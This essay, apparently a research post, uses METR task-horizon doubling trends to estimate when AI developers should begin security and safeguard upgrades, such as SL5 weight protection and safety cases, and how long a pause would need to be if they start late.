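| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
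| 5.3 hours | April 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

The bottom row now looks wrong. It has models reaching a task horizon of one working month by October 2026, but METR's November update reported only about a week. The remaining estimates span almost two years, from January 2027 to October 2028.

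With a year between ordering SL5 activation and releasing the model, the range puts the latest start between January 2026 and October 2027. A developer that orders activation in December 2026 could be anywhere from eleven months late to ten months early.

The exact doubling time matters much less for building SL5 from the beginning. Even for the latest date in the table, October 2028, a three-year upgrade had to start by October 2025. If human times are also wrong by a factor of 2.3 in the most favourable direction, the slowest case moves to about the middle of 2029, and the upgrade still had to start by mid-2026. This conclusion does depend on the 167-hour threshold and on these tasks being a good guide to danger.

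### Whether a horizon measures danger

A model's horizon measures its success on a particular set of mostly technical tasks. It doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or whether it will deceive its developer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, they don't involve other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges many of the ways its tasks differ from ordinary work.

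The November update supports part of this criticism. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A model that can finish a week-long programming task with checkable results may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research project.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task horizons based on figures from inside companies with those extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

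A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the same gap applied at 50 per cent success, and task horizons on real work doubled every four months, models would reach a working month of real research about 20 months later than in the example, around January 2029. Developers might then reach SL5 in time. Naam thinks progress on real work is slower than that, which would give developers even more time.

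OpenAI's own figures suggest that growth in task horizons isn't slow at every success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. In October they also completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, which is better than they did in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at those lower success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months.

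The relevant success rate depends on the danger. A company that wants to automate its research needs reliable agents, so Naam's 80 per cent figures apply. An attacker can often keep trying, so a lower rate can be enough. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

A model can also become dangerous before its task horizon reaches a working month. OpenAI placed Astra in its Critical category for cyber capabilities when the model's horizon was reportedly about 40 hours. Lowering the threshold from 167 hours to 40 moves every start date in the example about eight months earlier. Naam's figures support a higher threshold for automated research, but not for cyberattacks.

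Ideally, a developer should set each threshold using tests of the specific danger and use the horizon trend only to estimate how long it has before its models reach that threshold. If its best model scores 30 on a test of hacking skill and the danger begins at 60, the developer needs to know how fast scores on that test are rising. If it has no record of past scores, it can use the horizon trend as a substitute.

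### If the trend bends

Horizons may not keep doubling at the same rate, since the exponential trend only describes past data. When METR compared curves on its data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line, and METR says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing.

A moderate slowdown would make little difference to the example, because a working month (167 hours) is only about two doublings from a working week. Suppose the next doubling after September 2026 takes 20 per cent longer than four months, and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. Models would reach 167 hours in August 2027 instead of May. For a threshold ten doublings away, the same slowdown would add more than five years.

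Faster doubling is the more urgent possibility. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth of task horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from METR's 131 days to 69. The best horizon would then grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to 167 hours in late January 2027, and a six-month activation would have to start when the best horizon was 27 hours to finish before it reached 167.

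That calculation may exaggerate the speed. The index covers only one company and tasks that are easy to check, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check how it weighed these problems. Published horizons show little sign so far of a doubling in speed. But thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and those are the models a developer has to protect first.

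METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion. A developer whose upgrade is late therefore can't assume that progress will slow in time for it to catch up.

### What can shorten a lead time

A crash programme is the most obvious way to save time. Dean forecasts that a government-backed move from SL3 to SL5 would take 12 months, during which the task horizon would double three times at the four-month rate. For protection to be ready when the horizon reaches 167 hours, the work would have to start when it is 21 hours, which the trend reached in May 2026. If training and the safety case need another six months, the work would have had to start in November 2025, when the best horizon was about five hours.

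His forecast also assumes that AI will help with security, but a developer doesn't have that help when it most needs to start upgrading. And a government is likely to give an AI company top priority only after a frightening event, such as the theft in his scenario. A crash programme may protect the next model, but it is unlikely to come soon enough to protect the model that prompted it.

Preparing in advance saves more time than starting in a rush. If preparation cuts a three-year lead time to a six-month activation, task horizons grow less than threefold during the wait instead of 512-fold.

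AI can speed up the software part of an upgrade, but the gains will vary greatly between software tasks. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A researcher who has to adapt a debugging tool to work without direct access to the weights may get much less help than average.

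Faster coding doesn't speed up concrete work, chip manufacture or background checks. Suppose six months of a 36-month upgrade are software work, all of it on the critical path. If AI made that part ten times faster, the upgrade would still take 30.6 months, during which the best horizon would grow about 200-fold. The same speedup would shorten a six-month activation with two months of software work to 4.2 months, so the developer could wait to start until the best horizon reached 81 hours instead of 59.

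The same AI tools also speed up the models' progress. METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If AI made half the work in a six-month upgrade twice as fast, the upgrade would take four and a half months. But if it also cut the doubling time from four months to two, the horizon would grow almost fivefold during the shorter upgrade, compared with less than threefold during the original. The horizon grows less during an upgrade only if AI shortens the upgrade by a larger proportion than the doubling time.

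### How long a pause would have to be

A developer that starts too late can delay the dangerous model until its protection is ready. If the best horizon is now *h*, it has *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months until it reaches the threshold. The necessary pause is the lead time minus those months:

pause = *L* − *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

On the four-month trend, the best released model would reach 167 hours about five months after early December 2026. A developer that began a six-month activation at the start of that period would need to delay releasing such a model by about a month, and one that began a three-year upgrade would need to delay it by about 31 months. Protecting the weights during training as well would add six months to either delay.

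OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for 11 days to several weeks in 2026. Pauses of that length could cover a small shortfall in an activation or give staff time to repair safeguards. The record contains no evidence that a company would stop its most important training for two and a half years.

If a developer pauses before training a dangerous model, nobody can steal that model from it. But rivals could still train a similar model with weaker security, so the world may face the same danger at almost the same time. If rivals are six months behind, a developer that pauses for 31 months delays the first dangerous model by six months at most. A pause by every leading developer, or an agreement to slow down together, would delay it for everyone. Planners could then use a longer doubling time in all of these calculations.

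### When to start each upgrade

The starting points below assume a four-month doubling time and count back from the release of the first model that passes the threshold. They include 12 weeks for training and 14 for the safety case where the work has to come before those steps. Readers can use another threshold by dividing it by the number in the second column.

| Upgrade | Start when the best released horizon is the threshold divided by | For a threshold of 167 hours |
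|---|---|---|
| SL5 from the beginning, three years | About 1,450 | 7 minutes, passed by 2024 |
| Security like Anthropic's ASL-3, about 20 months | About 90 | 1.8 hours, passed in spring 2025 |
| SL5 activation, six months | 8 | 21 hours |
| A new safeguard design, six months | 5 | 34 hours |
| An update to existing safeguards, 12 weeks | 2.8 | 59 hours |
| Evidence and review for a safety case, 14 weeks | 1.7 | 96 hours |
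| Ability to stop a run or withdraw a model | Not applicable | Have it ready before every large run |

The developer should use a calendar date to decide when to start any upgrade that takes more than about a year. By the time a model's measured task horizon is long enough to justify such an upgrade, it is usually too late to start, and the earlier measurements that would have given enough warning come from models that could do only a few minutes' work. The developer can estimate the earliest plausible date for the dangerous model, subtract the lead time, and begin with the cheapest preparations.

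For upgrades that take between three months and a year, a task horizon can work as a trigger if the developer measures its own unreleased models. The developer should write the trigger down before the model exists and name someone who must act on it. Outsiders should divide the trigger horizon by a further 1.1 to 1.2, because METR usually takes two to four weeks to publish a result.

Quicker changes, such as adjusting a classifier, can wait until a test shows they are needed, because the task horizon grows by less than 10 per cent in two weeks.

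How early to start also depends on how much worse it is to finish late than early. Suppose each month of finishing too early causes a loss of *a*, such as rent on an empty hall, and each month of finishing too late causes a loss of *b*. Starting a month sooner wastes *a* if the upgrade would have been on time anyway and saves *b* if it would have been late. The expected waste and saving are equal when the chance of being late is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If a late month is nine times as bad as an early one, the developer should accept only a 10 per cent chance of being late, and plan for a date near the early end of its range instead of the middle.

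It also needs a plan for the other end of the range. thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. This means choosing preparations that keep their value for several years. A vetted security team will still be useful if the dangerous model arrives in 2029, whereas a data hall designed around one generation of chips may not be.

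The developer should repeat the calculation whenever a new model or a new estimate of the doubling time appears. If the latest start date has already passed, the developer can use the pause formula to calculate the shortfall and decide before training begins whether to wait that long, accept weaker protection or train a less capable model.
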